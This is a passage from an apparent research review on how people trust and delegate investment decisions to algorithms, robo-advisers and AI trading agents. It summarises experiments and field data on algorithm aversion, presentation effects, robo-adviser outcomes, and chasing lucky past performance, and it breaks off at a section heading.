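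People also wanted more risk when they delegated. On a scale from 1 to 4, participants who delegated rated the risk in their own decisions at 2.58 but asked the agent for 2.84. Holzmeister and colleagues connect this to a theory of "money doctors", in which a trusted manager gives anxious clients the confidence to take risks. An owner who sets up a trading agent might likewise hold a riskier portfolio than they would dare to choose themselves.

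These results probably overstate people's trust in trading agents. The experiment displayed every asset's possible returns, so an algorithm could calculate the best portfolio for a chosen level of risk, and participants read in the instructions that it did. No agent can do that with real shares. Participants also kept their original 100 kronor whatever happened, and people may be less willing to delegate when they can lose their savings. Fewer than 7% of the people invited completed the study, and those with no interest in investing may have dropped out.

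### When the investment raises a moral question

*Robo-investment aversion* (Niszczota and Kaszás, 2020) reports five online experiments with 3,828 participants, who overall preferred human fund managers to algorithms by 0.39 standard deviations. In the first experiment, participants rated how acceptable it would be for either a fund manager or a computer algorithm to exclude companies in morally controversial industries from their pension fund. The human scored 2.95 out of 5 and the algorithm 2.64. Warning participants that the exclusions might slightly reduce their returns made no difference, and people who knew more about investing were no more accepting of the algorithm.

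In Niszczota and Kaszás's second experiment, participants preferred humans to machines for ordinary companies as well as controversial ones, although the researchers had expected moral questions to make people warier of machines. The clearest exception was the fourth experiment, where participants chose between knowledgeable humans and a neural network and earned a bonus for picking the more accurate adviser. They showed no general aversion to the algorithm, though they chose it less often for controversial stocks. In the fifth, participants again preferred humans after learning that the humans and the algorithm had performed about equally well on an earlier task.

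The Swedish participants had to decide who would earn money for them, whereas participants in the first three of Niszczota and Kaszás's experiments gave an opinion on what an algorithm should be allowed to do. That opinion also involves legitimacy and responsibility. A person could believe that machines should not judge tobacco companies and still let one manage their own index funds. The Swedish experiment and Niszczota and Kaszás's fourth experiment are better evidence of whether people will delegate their own money, and neither found a general aversion to algorithms.

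People can be more willing to delegate a decision to an AI when the decision has moral weight. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave 5,639 participants a real decision about a donation, which they could make themselves or delegate. More people wanted to delegate when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person. Delegating made participants feel less responsible, especially when they delegated to an AI. When the stakes were real, they also adjusted their beliefs about the AI's ability in ways that could justify delegating.

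In that case, people wanted to delegate first and trust followed, which is a poor way to calibrate it. Similarly, Holzmeister and colleagues found that, across all three agents, participants who said they tended to blame others were more likely to delegate. This relationship was not statistically significant for the algorithm alone, so it is uncertain to what extent people choose an investment algorithm to have something to blame.

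Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, proposes a way to tell whether people avoid algorithms because of mistaken beliefs or plain dislike. In her model, a person approves an algorithm's work if its expected quality meets a threshold set by how much they dislike accepting work from algorithms. Better information about the work reduces the influence of prior beliefs about what algorithms can do, but doesn't change the threshold. If a preference for humans disappears as the information improves, it must therefore have come from beliefs. In her experiment, participants judged answers to economic questions labelled as coming from human economists or AI chatbots, and did not systematically favour the human answers.

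By this reasoning, the fifth experiment by Niszczota and Kaszás seems more like evidence of dislike, since people preferred humans even after seeing similar results. But performance on an earlier task is imperfect evidence of future skill, so some participants may have expected the humans to do better next time.

### Trust from presentation and brand

Some product features raise trust or compliance without showing how well the product invests. Breuer, Breuer and Renerken demonstrated this with a robo-adviser they built for *In Design and Humans we Trust?*. Students and others recruited through a German university divided a hypothetical €50,000 among shares or funds, answered questions, received a recommendation and could then change their portfolio. Their earnings depended on how the portfolio performed.

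Breuer and colleagues compared a short and a long questionnaire for software that gives financial advice. The short one asked a single question about risk tolerance. The long one asked the same question and 22 more, about matters such as income, wealth and trading experience. The software did not use the additional answers, so they did not improve its recommendation. The researchers expected the long questionnaire to inspire more trust, as a thorough medical examination might. It had no significant effect on trust, and people followed the advice less than they did after the short one.

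The researchers also compared a plain version, which used formal language in black and white, with a friendlier one that used colours, smileys and colloquial language. Both gave the same advice. The friendly version did not significantly raise reported trust, but participants followed its advice somewhat more. That effect was significant only at the 10% level, and only after the researchers controlled for personality and cultural attitudes, so it needs a larger test.

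Conversation can have a similar influence. Hildebrand and Bergner (2021), in *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust*, found that people trusted a robo-adviser more when it had a conversational style. This is a particular concern for agents built on language models, which converse fluently even when they trade badly. Robinhood's customers name their agent and chat with it about strategy, which may make it feel more like a trusted colleague before it has bought anything.

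*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports that, across five studies with 1,167 participants, people used an algorithm more in financial or healthcare tasks when it was labeled "learning." The label could be informative if the algorithm does improve with experience, but it doesn't show a trading app's customers how accurate the agent is now or how quickly it is improving.

A bank's brand is some evidence of honesty and security, because the bank has a reputation to lose and answers to a regulator, but it is weaker evidence of skill at picking shares. Webb (2026), in *AI & Delegation and Source Labelling*, registered a trial at the University of New South Wales to test whether people follow a recommendation more readily when it comes from a "Bank Advisor" or an "AI Advisor". The plan was for 600 Australian adults to choose credit cards, see a recommendation with one of these labels or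 no label, and then accept or override it.

The trial was due to run on 16 and 17 February 2026, but its registry entry still had no results in May. The trial may also be too small to detect a modest effect. Its plan gives about 12 percentage points as the smallest difference it could reliably detect between the main groups, but the usual formula, with 150 people in each group, gives about 16.

### A human in the process

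Many investment firms offer a human adviser alongside their software, and Breuer and colleagues tested the effect of adding one. In their first experiment, 135 participants used a robo-adviser without a human adviser. In the second, 84 participants spoke by video to an employee of a large German bank. The employee asked the questions, entered the answers into the same robo-adviser and read out its recommendation as their own.

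Trust in the adviser was 0.43 points higher on a five-point scale when a human was involved, even though the same algorithm produced the recommendation in both cases.

However, participants did not follow the advice more closely when a human was present. Breuer and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a person's first portfolio and the recommended one remained at the end. If someone began with 80% in shares, was advised to hold 40% and finished with 60%, half of the gap remained. In the researchers' full model, the presence of a human increased the remaining fraction by about 0.19 for people who scored zero on a measure of discomfort with uncertainty, and by more for people with higher scores.

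Breuer and colleagues attribute this to betrayal aversion, a reluctance to risk being let down by a person that goes beyond the reluctance to lose money. Someone might accept a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 on the roll of a die but refuse the same odds when losing would mean that an adviser had cheated them. A human adviser carries this risk of betrayal, while software may seem not to. A customer could therefore like and trust the banker more but still hesitate to follow the banker's advice.

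The evidence for the rise in trust is stronger than the evidence for the fall in acceptance, which was significant only at the 10% level and disappeared without the controls for personality and culture. The model also compared people who reported equal trust. People with more trust followed the advice more closely, so this comparison leaves out any acceptance that the human gained by raising trust. The researchers conclude that the overall effect was still negative. They did not measure fear of betrayal directly, and some participants may instead have been unconvinced because the bankers followed a script and gave no reasons for the recommendation.

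If betrayal aversion makes people less willing to take human advice, it could also help explain why the Swedish participants preferred the algorithm. An AI agent would then start with an advantage, as long as customers see it as a neutral tool. A friendly name and conversational manner raise trust, but they might weaken that advantage by making the agent seem more like someone who could betray customers. None of these experiments tested that possibility.

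### What people say in surveys

Surveys from 2026 show more hesitation about money than most of the experiments do. SEON, a company that sells fraud-prevention software, surveyed 2,026 US adults and found that 68% used an AI agent every week, while 50% were uncomfortable with one using their payment card. If both figures cover the whole sample, at least 18% of respondents used an agent weekly and were uncomfortable with one using their card. These answers are consistent, since an agent can do tasks such as summarising emails without access to the user's money. SEON has a commercial interest in concern about payment security, which is a reason to look for similar results elsewhere.

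Between April and July, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 US adults with experience of AI about tasks in nine areas of life (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). For a personal finance task, 17.0% would have an AI do all of it, 18.7% would have it do none, and the rest wanted something in between. Respondents were keener to automate travel and communication tasks, and less keen to automate health tasks.

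Across all the tasks, respondents rated their trust in human workers at 3.41 out of 5 and their trust in AI agents at 3.02. They trusted a team of a human and an AI about as much as a human alone. Respondents who rated their trust in the AI one point higher wanted 0.47 points more automation on a five-point scale. Respondents were especially concerned about privacy in personal finance, but this concern did not predict how much they would delegate once the researchers accounted for trust and other factors.

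When respondents described in their own words how the AI should work, many wanted it to do much of the task while they stayed involved. Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy. But only 8.8% of the usable answers included an explicit request to review, approve or have the final say. The question didn't mention approval, so more people would probably want it if a company offered it.

Surveys like these are good at showing which tasks worry people more, because each person rates several tasks on the same scale. They are much weaker evidence of how many people will delegate, or how much money. Respondents risk nothing by saying yes and don't have to picture a particular company, a fee or a limit on losses. Wheeler's respondents also knew more about AI than most people, with 88% describing themselves as at least moderately knowledgeable.

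People's stated attitudes can also differ from their choices. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that where people preferred AI, the preference was stronger in their stated attitudes than in their behavior. In Niszczota and Kaszás's fourth experiment, by contrast, the general preference for humans disappeared when participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. A survey could therefore overstate or understate people's willingness to use a trading agent.

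Nor can willingness to delegate show whether trust is well calibrated, because the surveys measured neither the agent's reliability nor the respondent's own.

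## Who adopts robo-advisers and how they fare

Brokerage and savings records show what people did with their own money and how their portfolios changed afterwards. The most detailed records come from robo-advisers in India, the United States and France. But customers choose whether to sign up, which makes the robo-adviser's effect harder to isolate than in a laboratory experiment. Someone who adopts a robo-adviser may have just decided to take investing seriously, and might have improved their portfolio without it.

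### A portfolio tool for Indian shareholders

In July 2015, a large Indian brokerage gave its clients a free tool called the Portfolio Optimizer. It loaded a client's shares, used three years of daily prices to estimate how they moved together, and calculated the mix with the highest expected Sharpe ratio. It could also add as many as 15 heavily traded shares. The client compared the current and proposed portfolios and could place all the trades with one click.

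*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) studied about 12,700 clients who used a robo-advising tool between its launch and early 2017. Users were similar to other clients in age and sex, but they were richer and more active. In January 2016 the median user held 12 investments, compared with five for the median non-user. Users traded about 50% more often and chose slightly better shares, though both groups' purchases later trailed the market.

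The tool most helped clients who held very few stocks. Those who started with one or two roughly doubled that number, and their returns improved relative to the market. Clients with more than ten stocks ended up holding slightly fewer and performed no better. Average trading fees rose by about 15%, and the increase came from clients who were already diversified.

A simple calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose every share has a volatility of 30% and any two shares have a correlation of 0.3. An equal mix of n shares then has this volatility:

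portfolio volatility = 30% × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × 0.3)

Holding four shares instead of two cuts volatility from about 24% to 21%, but holding 14 instead of 12 cuts it by only about 0.2 percentage points. The median user therefore had little to gain from further diversification.

These results compare the same clients before and after they used the tool. To separate the tool's effect from clients' own decisions to invest differently, D'Acunto and colleagues used records of phone calls that the brokerage's human advisers made to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients whom advisers called the same day but who did not pick up.

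In this comparison, based on the phone calls, people with few shares still diversified, but the estimated fall in volatility was close to zero. Before-and-after figures had shown an average drop of about 2 percentage points a year. The phone-call estimate used only 509 clients, however. Users' returns were also an estimated 3.1 percentage points higher in a single month, which would compound to more than 40% a year and is far too large to expect again. The comparison doesn't completely remove self-selection either, because it leaves out clients who answered the phone and declined to use the tool.

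The evidence on trading habits is more consistent. Before using the tool, clients sold a larger proportion of their holdings that had gained than of those that had lost, a pattern known as the disposition effect. The difference was about 2 percentage points, and it shrank by roughly 30% after they started using the tool. The phone comparison also found a reduction. Part of the reduction may be automatic, since the optimiser's trades don't depend on what the client originally paid. Clients' habit of buying shares that had recently risen barely changed.

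In a presentation of the study, D'Acunto and colleagues reported that clients spent more time on the phone with the brokerage's human advisers after adopting the robo-adviser.

### Vanguard's hybrid service

*The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) examines Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, which also handles the trading. A human adviser explains a plan, and once the client accepts it, software builds the portfolio, mostly from index funds. The software follows one of five preset schedules for how much risk to take as the client's goal approaches. It checks the portfolio every quarter and trades if the mix has drifted too far.

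The sample was 55,202 people who had managed their own Vanguard accounts, joined between 2015 and 2017, and stayed for at least six months. Their median age was 65 and their median balance was about $408,000.

| Average across clients | Month before joining | Sixth month after |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Index funds, as a share of fund holdings | 46% | 81% |
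| International funds, as a share of fund holdings | 11% | 31% |
| Annual cost of funds | 0.23% | 0.10% |

Some clients had moved money into cash while preparing to join, so the first column exaggerates how much cash they usually held. Rossi and Utkus therefore used the sixth month before joining as the baseline for performance. Between that month and six months after joining, the average Sharpe ratio rose 16%, from 0.329 to 0.382. The improvement came entirely from lower risk. Volatility fell from 9.3% to 7.8%, while the expected return above cash fell slightly, from 3.2% to 3.0%.

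Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive because clients chose to join. Clients did not know the formula the software used to pick their new portfolios, so self-selection can hardly explain what those portfolios contained. It is harder to know what clients would have done with their old portfolios if they had not joined.

Fees reduce the benefit. The fees on clients' funds fell by 0.13 percentage points, but the service charged 0.30% a year on most balances, so clients' total costs rose from 0.23% to 0.40%. The Sharpe ratios appear to leave out the advisory fee. Subtracting the extra 0.17 percentage points from the return would reduce the improvement in the ratio from 0.05 to roughly 0.03.

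A more expensive service could erase the gain. PLANADVISER's *Morningstar IDs Best Robo-Advisers of 2025* (2025) put the total cost of Titan, a US robo-adviser, at 1.87% a year for a $15,000 account. That is more than half of the 3% that Vanguard's clients could expect to earn above cash.

The clients who gained most had held few shares before joining. Those who had held none could expect their Sharpe ratio to rise by about 0.3, partly because cash earns nothing above the risk-free rate, so an all-cash account starts with a ratio near zero. Some of these clients may have held shares elsewhere, but Rossi and Utkus found a similar average improvement, 15%, among about 8,000 clients who seemed to keep most of their wealth in the service.

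People with more to gain were also somewhat more likely to join. Of 319,147 investors who had shown interest, 31% signed up, and those with expensive funds, a lot of cash or a volatile portfolio were more likely to do so. An investor whose fund fees were one standard deviation higher was 3.5 percentage points more likely to join and slightly less likely to leave later.

But the pattern is weak. Together, the characteristics Rossi and Utkus measured explained only about 4% of the variation in who joined. An appointment scheduled by a human adviser was associated with an increase of 7 to 8 percentage points in the chance of joining, about twice the difference associated with fund fees. Advisers may have contacted people who already seemed keen, so the appointment itself probably accounts for only part of the increase.

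Human contact may also help keep clients. After four years, about 76% of clients with less than $500,000 remained, compared with almost 90% of those with $1 million to $5 million. Those with less than $500,000 had no dedicated adviser and were still about twice as likely to leave after controlling for wealth.

### Alerts in French savings plans

In August 2017, a large French asset manager added a robo-adviser to its employee savings plans but left every decision to the saver. Savers answer questions about their finances and attitude to risk, and the robo-adviser recommends a mix of the funds their employer already offers. If the portfolio later drifts too far from the agreed mix, they receive an email suggesting that they log in and rebalance.

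By November 2018, about 647,000 employees had access to the robo-adviser. About 190,000 had begun signing up, but fewer than 15,000, or 2.3% of those with access, had subscribed. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) compares these subscribers with a sample of 20,000 people who had begun signing up and then declined. Both groups had shown interest, which removes some of the self-selection. The main results were similar when subscribers were compared with people who had ignored the offer, or whose employers had never made it.

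Subscribers raised the proportion of their savings in shares by about 3 percentage points, compared with an average of 22%. They also logged in more often, and their returns rose by about 2.6 percentage points a year relative to those of people who declined.

The alerts give better evidence of cause and effect, because market movements largely determine when they arrive. Bianchi and Brière knew the rule that triggered the alerts, so they could work out when people who had declined the service would have received one. An alert raised the chance of rebalancing that month by about 29 percentage points relative to that group. It also moved subscribers' holdings of shares about 4 percentage points closer to their target, from an average of 6.2 points away. One weakness is that people who declined had never agreed to a target, so the researchers had to assume they wanted to keep the mix they held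 when they declined.

Even subscribers rebalanced after only 44% of alerts on average, but this fell to 22.5% during the market falls of late 2018 and early 2020. Restoring the asset mix after a fall usually means buying shares, which many people are reluctant to do then. When subscribers did rebalance, they followed the recommendation about 85% of the time.

This hesitation cost the average saver very little. Bianchi and Brière compared subscribers' returns with those they would have earned if the software had rebalanced automatically. The average difference was 0.025 percentage points a year in one calculation and 0.054 in another. But results varied widely. The worst-affected 5% of savers gave up at least 2.9 points a year, while a saver at the opposite end gained 1.3 points by not following the software exactly.

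The researchers attribute almost half of subscribers' higher returns, about 1.2 percentage points a year, to better rebalancing. But subscribers lost almost nothing by ignoring more than half of the alerts, so following the rest probably didn't add 1.2 points. People who declined the service may instead have traded in harmful ways, such as buying after prices had risen, or chosen different funds with a similar proportion of shares. The alerts clearly changed what savers did, but their effect on returns is much less certain.

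### Advice or automatic trading

An experiment can avoid self-selection by assigning the robo-adviser at random. In *On the benefits of robo-advice in financial markets*, Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2023) invited 1,000 people in the UK to invest £50 over ten weeks in a simulated market. Some were to invest alone, some to receive advice from an algorithm, and some to have the algorithm invest for them unless they overrode it. The researchers paid 100 randomly chosen participants the final value of their portfolios.

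Almost 80% of each group took part, so the prospect of help neither attracted people nor put them off. By the final week, however, 38% of the people investing alone had put everything into a cash-like asset that steadily lost value, compared with 25% of those who received advice and 0.4% of those with automatic trading. After allowing for risk, participants with automatic trading ended up better off than those investing alone by the equivalent of almost £7.50.

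Two features of the experiment make automatic trading look better than it is. The algorithm knew the true odds, which no real robo-adviser does, and participants who did nothing stayed invested. But inertia is also common among real savers. In an overview, the US think tank Brookings similarly concludes from field research that the most successful robo-advisers agree a plan with the client and then carry it out automatically, because people tend to lose interest in advice that demands continual effort. The French savers are a partial exception, since they kept paying more attention after subscribing and lost little on average by staying in control.

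### Do the people who would gain most adopt?

At the Indian brokerage, the investors who most needed help mostly did not adopt the robo-adviser, which appealed to active clients who were already diversified. At Vanguard, investors who needed help were more likely to adopt, but only slightly. The French evidence is less direct, because subscribers had smaller balances than the people who declined (about €14,000 against €21,000), but both groups held the same proportion in shares before the service began. Ge and colleagues (2021) found that peer-to-peer lenders with more defaults adopted a robo-adviser less, and in an experiment by Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), the worst traders adopted an algorithm least.

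The findings may differ partly because the studies covered different people. Rossi and Utkus analysed people who had already shown interest in advice, so their figures can't show whether those who most needed it had considered it. The Indian comparison covered everyone who traded. The people with the most to gain may also be missing from all of these samples. Brookings points out that robo-advisers rarely serve low-income households, which often have debts to reduce and little to invest.

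Promotion seems to have mattered at least as much as need. Requests for the Indian tool peaked during the brokerage's two big marketing campaigns, and Vanguard's investors were more likely to join when an adviser had arranged to speak to them. Customers don't learn from a campaign or a phone call how much they personally would gain, but a brokerage could estimate this from their holdings. Warning someone that 80% of their savings is in two companies would probably help them calibrate their trust more than an advertisement sent to everybody.

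The low take-up of 2.3% does not by itself prove underreliance, because it combines savers who stood to gain very different amounts. A French saver who already held a sensible mix of assets and rebalanced it once a year would have gained little by subscribing, while one who held only cash for a retirement 30 years away might have gained a great deal.

### An established market

Robo-advisers manage more money than trading agents do. Vanguard's hybrid service alone managed $115 billion in February 2019, more than 400 times what Robinhood's agent accounts held in October 2026. According to Rossi and Utkus, Vanguard's service was larger in 2019 than all other robo-advisers combined, which implies that the whole market was below $230 billion. Lambrecht and colleagues cite an industry estimate of more than $2 trillion for 2023. Growth alone is unlikely to explain the gap, so the two figures are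 probably based on different definitions of a robo-adviser.

The American market has also been consolidating. The investment research firm Morningstar (2025) assessed slightly fewer robo-advisers in 2025 than in 2024. J.P. Morgan had closed its service in late 2023, and Betterment had bought the Marcus business. Such closures may reflect providers' low profits, so they are weak evidence that customers lost trust.

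### Why this trust does not pass to a trading agent

A Vanguard client had good reason to trust the portfolio before the software made any trades. Spreading money over thousands of companies limits the loss when one fails, and cheaper funds leave more of the return for the client. Both benefits follow from arithmetic and don't require anyone to predict which shares will rise, so the client can judge them without waiting decades for a track record.

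The client could hardly have detected the improvement from their returns. If the old and new portfolios had a correlation of 0.9, it would take roughly 270 years of returns to distinguish a Sharpe ratio of 0.382 from one of 0.329 at the usual significance level. Rossi and Utkus could detect the improvement because they examined the holdings of thousands of clients.

Clients can also learn more from each other's results when their software follows similar rules. After joining, most Vanguard clients held between 40% and 85% in shares, compared with 25% to 100% before, and much of their money was in the same few funds. Customers of a trading agent give it different instructions, and even identical instructions can lead to different returns, as in Wang's simulations. One customer's good returns are therefore poor evidence of how another will do.

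An agent that looks for promising semiconductor companies depends on its ability to choose shares, and no comparable arithmetic argument supports relying on that ability. It may also diversify less than the number of holdings suggests, because chip makers tend to rise and fall together. Under the earlier formula, ten shares have a volatility of about 18% if their correlation is 0.3, and 24% if it is 0.6.

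The Indian tool is a closer precedent for such an agent than Vanguard's service. It chose individual shares using only three years of price data and probably favoured those that had recently done well. Users who were already diversified paid more in fees and earned no better returns.

A customer can ask an AI agent to do a robo-adviser's job, such as holding three broad index funds in fixed proportions and rebalancing every quarter. The reasons for holding that portfolio then apply in full, and the customer mainly has to check that the agent follows the rule. If the customer later tells the agent to put a fifth of the account into anything that looks promising, the evidence from robo-advisers supports trusting it only with the other four-fifths.

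## How trust grows during a good run

Once an agent is running, its owner can see whether orders go through correctly and whether the account balance rises or falls. In experiments, people learn too slowly from clear successes, such as a run of correct answers. When success is mostly luck, as investment returns are over short periods, they often read too much into it and back whoever has earned the most.

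### Learning from correct answers

Biswas and colleagues tracked this learning one answer at a time in an experiment with a simulated AI. Each of the 240 participants faced ten trials on each of three tasks, for a total of 7,200. The AI was right 30% of the time for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for images, and the researchers varied the order of the tasks. After each trial, participants saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, then estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

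To find out how firmly participants held their starting estimates, the researchers asked them before each task what they would think of the AI if its next answer were right, and what they would think if it were wrong. Someone who would barely change their mind in either case holds a firm belief. The beta-binomial rule, applied to one answer at a time, then gives the correct step:

change in estimate = (outcome − current estimate) / (n + t)

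The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the trial number, and n is the weight of the starting belief, measured in imaginary earlier answers. A participant who starts at 60% with n = 9 should move to 64% after one correct answer. On average, participants moved 0.52 times as far as the formula requires, so this participant would move to about 62%.

Other ways of estimating n gave similar results, between 0.47 and 0.49. The true pace may be somewhat faster, because n comes from participants' rough guesses about their own future opinions, and errors in those guesses would tend to make it look slower.

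Participants' opinions of the AI were also fairly weakly related to whether they delegated to it. When a participant's estimate of the AI was 10 points higher, the odds that they would let it answer were about 20% higher, enough to raise an even chance of delegating to about 55%. Among people with the same opinion of the AI, those who were 10 points more confident in themselves had about 14% lower odds of delegating.

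These figures imply that reliance grows slowly during a good run. Ten correct answers in a row should raise the participant in the example from 60% to 81%. At the observed pace, they would reach only about 71%, and if they had started out undecided about delegating, they would then delegate only a little more than half the time.

### From travel bookings to a brokerage account

Participants also carried part of their opinion of the AI into the next task, 3 points out of every 10 in the main analysis and 4.3 in a simpler one.

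Suppose two people have had the same agent book their travel for a year. One believes it gets 95% of bookings right, and the other believes 55%. Both then open a brokerage account for it and guess how often the shares it picks will beat the market. If the person with less trust in its bookings guesses 50%, the experiment implies that the other will guess between 62% and 67%.

Slow learning would then preserve the difference. Suppose the impressed customer initially expects 62% of the agent's picks to beat the market, and gives that estimate as much weight as 20 observed picks. If half of the next 20 picks beat the market, Bayes' rule would lower the estimate to 56%. A customer who learned at half that pace would still be at 59%.

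However, good bookings would not cause all of that head start, because some people expect more of every machine. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation began each task with an estimate about 8 points higher. When Biswas and colleagues removed such differences by comparing participants only with themselves, the carry-over fell to 0.4 points for every 10 and was no longer statistically significant. That figure is probably too low, because a high starting estimate in the second task also raises the final estimate there, which lowers the measured carry-over.

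The AI's actual accuracy is a cleaner test because the researchers set it, so participants' personalities could not affect it. When the AI was right 90% of the time in one task instead of 30%, participants' starting estimates in the next task were about 5 points higher. This is the best available measure of how much good performance itself carries over to the next task. Participants had seen only ten trials, though, and a year of faultless bookings would probably raise their estimates more.

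Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as an error, which suits their experiment but is too strict for a real agent. A model that reads dates and prices correctly when it books a flight will probably also read the quantity and ticker symbol correctly when it places an order, so the customer has some reason to trust it to fill in the order form. But the bookings are almost no evidence that it can pick shares. Participants gave a single estimate for each task, so the experiment can't show whether people would distinguish between these two kinds of trust.

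### When people already know the algorithm is better

A customer with a brokerage account has to compare the agent's record with their own judgement. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) studied that comparison with 143 students in Germany in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*. In each of 40 rounds, the students either forecast whether a share price would rise or fall or let an algorithm do it, and they earned €0.50 if the forecast was correct. They knew from the instructions that the algorithm was right 70% of the time, while guessing from the price chart was right about half the time. Using the algorithm in every round would therefore earn €14 on average, compared with about €10 for guessing.

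After each round, students saw how the price had moved, what they had earned, and what they would have earned by always using the algorithm. They handed the algorithm 25% of decisions in the first five rounds, 42% in the next five and 51% in the last five. Almost all of the increase came in the first 20 rounds. Of the students, 79 used the algorithm more in the last five rounds than in the first five, 17 used it less and 47 did not change.

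The students already knew how accurate the algorithm was, so they could learn little about it from its successes. Filiz and colleagues argue that the feedback instead corrected the students' inflated view of their own forecasts. This is plausible, but every student received the feedback, so the experiment can't rule out other causes, such as growing tired of guessing.

Some of the early reluctance is also understandable, because a student who guesses at random has about a 24% chance of matching or beating the algorithm over ten rounds. Over 40 rounds, the chance falls to about 4%, so by the end few students could have had a record that justified guessing. Students still made almost half of the last forecasts themselves, which may be partly because they enjoyed it or wanted to stay in charge.

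Customers of a trading agent have less information than these students had. Nobody can tell them the agent's true accuracy, and their app doesn't normally show what they would have earned by trading on their own.

### The first manager people meet

Trust can also depend on who manages the money first. In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues (2021) had 103 online participants invest with four fund managers in turn, two humans and two algorithms. Each game lasted 24 rounds. In every round, participants forecast the fund's return, chose whether to invest, and then saw the result. The researchers paired each human with an algorithm that produced nearly identical returns.

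Overall, participants invested about equally often with algorithmic and human managers. But those who had met an algorithm first invested with algorithms in 6.9 percentage points more rounds than with humans, while those who had met a human first invested with algorithms in 3.3 points fewer. The difference arose largely because people who started with an algorithm were willing to invest with one at a lower forecast return. This mattered more than any rise in their forecasts.

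The managers did equally well, so the effect can't come from better early results. Perhaps the first manager came to seem normal. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. If the effect holds, someone who makes their first investment through an AI agent will ask less of agents later than someone who started with a human adviser, even if both have seen the same returns.

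Fenneman and colleagues also found that when a fund beat a participant's forecast by 2 percentage points, the participant raised the next forecast by about 1.2 points. That is a large response, given that returns averaged zero over each game, but it is not clear evidence of overreaction. The researchers had built a boom or a slump into the middle of each game, and following recent returns was partly sensible while the boom or slump lasted.

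### Copying the luckiest investor

The clearest evidence that people mistake luck for skill comes from copy trading, where investors pick a trader from a ranking and software repeats that person's trades in the investors' accounts. Although these investors are copying a human, their choice resembles picking an AI agent by its past profits.

Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Copy Trading*, ran a laboratory version with 176 students. Participants chose one of four assets, each with a starting price of 100, and could sell it at any time over 40 periods. The safest asset's price never changed. In each period, the riskiest had a 4% chance of crashing to 50 and staying there, and was otherwise equally likely to rise by 10% or fall by 3%. Anyone who held it for all 40 periods had about an 80% chance of a crash. Participants could simulate the assets as often as they liked beforehand,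 so they could see how much luck mattered.

Everyone then chose again. One group repeated the task unchanged. Another first saw a ranking of 80 earlier participants by profit, with the asset each had held. A third saw the same ranking and could also copy someone on it, which meant receiving whatever that person earned in their own second attempt.

| Group | Participants | Chose the riskiest asset, or copied someone who had held it |
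|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 80 | 32.5% |
| Ranking | 48 | 47.9% |
| Ranking and option to copy | 48 | 65% |

The ranking changed behaviour even without the option to copy. The additional effect of that option is less certain, because the last two groups differ by only eight people.

Of the 48 people who could copy, 17 did, and 12 of those 17 copied the top earner. Nearly a third of this group looked only at the five most profitable results, so they never saw what happened to people whose risky asset had crashed. Judging by participants' earlier choices between lotteries, only one of the 48 liked risk enough to want the riskiest asset. Cautious people were, if anything, more likely to copy.

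The copiers then did well because the top earner switched to a much safer asset in the second attempt and made a good profit. Most copiers had meant to follow a high-risk strategy and didn't know it had changed. A customer who picks an agent for its record runs the same risk if the agent's owner has since changed the model or the instructions. After making a profit, the copiers would also have wrongly concluded that following the leader works.

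Users of real copy-trading platforms also concentrate on a few traders. In May 2018, Apesteguia and colleagues collected public data from four platforms. Depending on the platform, only 1.1% to 8.7% of ranked traders had any copiers. The most popular 5% of copied traders accounted for 61% of all copying relationships on ZuluTrade and 93% on eToro. Mutual fund investors seem to behave similarly. Apesteguia and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Sirri and Tufano, which found that only the very best performers attracted new money. The leaders may have been skilled, but the best of thousands of records would look impressive even if it were due to luck.

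### A record of earnings beside a measure of skill

People might follow past earnings only because they lack better information. Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026) tested this in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* by sometimes providing better information. In their main experiment, 589 participants in the UK chose between lotteries or built portfolios from them. Participants could instead pay a fee to use the choice of one of five earlier participants.

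The researchers gave each of the five people a quality rating based on how much money that person's choices had wasted. Earnings were a far worse guide to quality because they depended on coin tosses and often came from a different task, as the instructions warned participants. In a third of cases, they came from a task where every option was equally good.

| What participants could see | Delegations that went to people with a high quality rating |
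|---|---|
| Quality and earnings | About half |
| Earnings without quality | Under 10% |
| Quality without earnings | Over 90% |

All participants could also see a rating of how much risk each person took. The researchers had selected the five so that the two with low quality ratings had the highest earnings, so these figures show what people do when luck and skill conflict, but not how often that happens. Following earnings was an understandable choice for participants who saw earnings and no quality rating. It is harder to defend for those in the first row, who could see the quality ratings, which were a better guide, and still gave half of their delegations to the high earners.

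Displaying earnings affected whom people chose to delegate to and how they reacted to the fee, but had no significant effect on how many delegated. Raising the fee from 10 pence to £1 reduced delegation by 17 percentage points when earnings were hidden, and by less than half as much when they were visible. A better decision was typically worth about 10 pence, so hardly anyone should have paid £1. Freer and colleagues suggest that earnings of £2.50 to £8.50 made the fee look small. A trading app that displays an agent's gains in large type might likewise draw attention away from what the agent costs.

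Delegation is also an imperfect measure of trust. About half of the participants spent money to delegate a choice between two equally good options, even though skill could not improve the result. The researchers attributed this to a wish to avoid the decision or have someone else to blame.

Lambrecht and colleagues speculate that customers would chase past performance in the same way if they could choose among several robo-advisers. Their experiment did not test this, because each participant was given at most one.

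### Why people underreact to some successes and overreact to others

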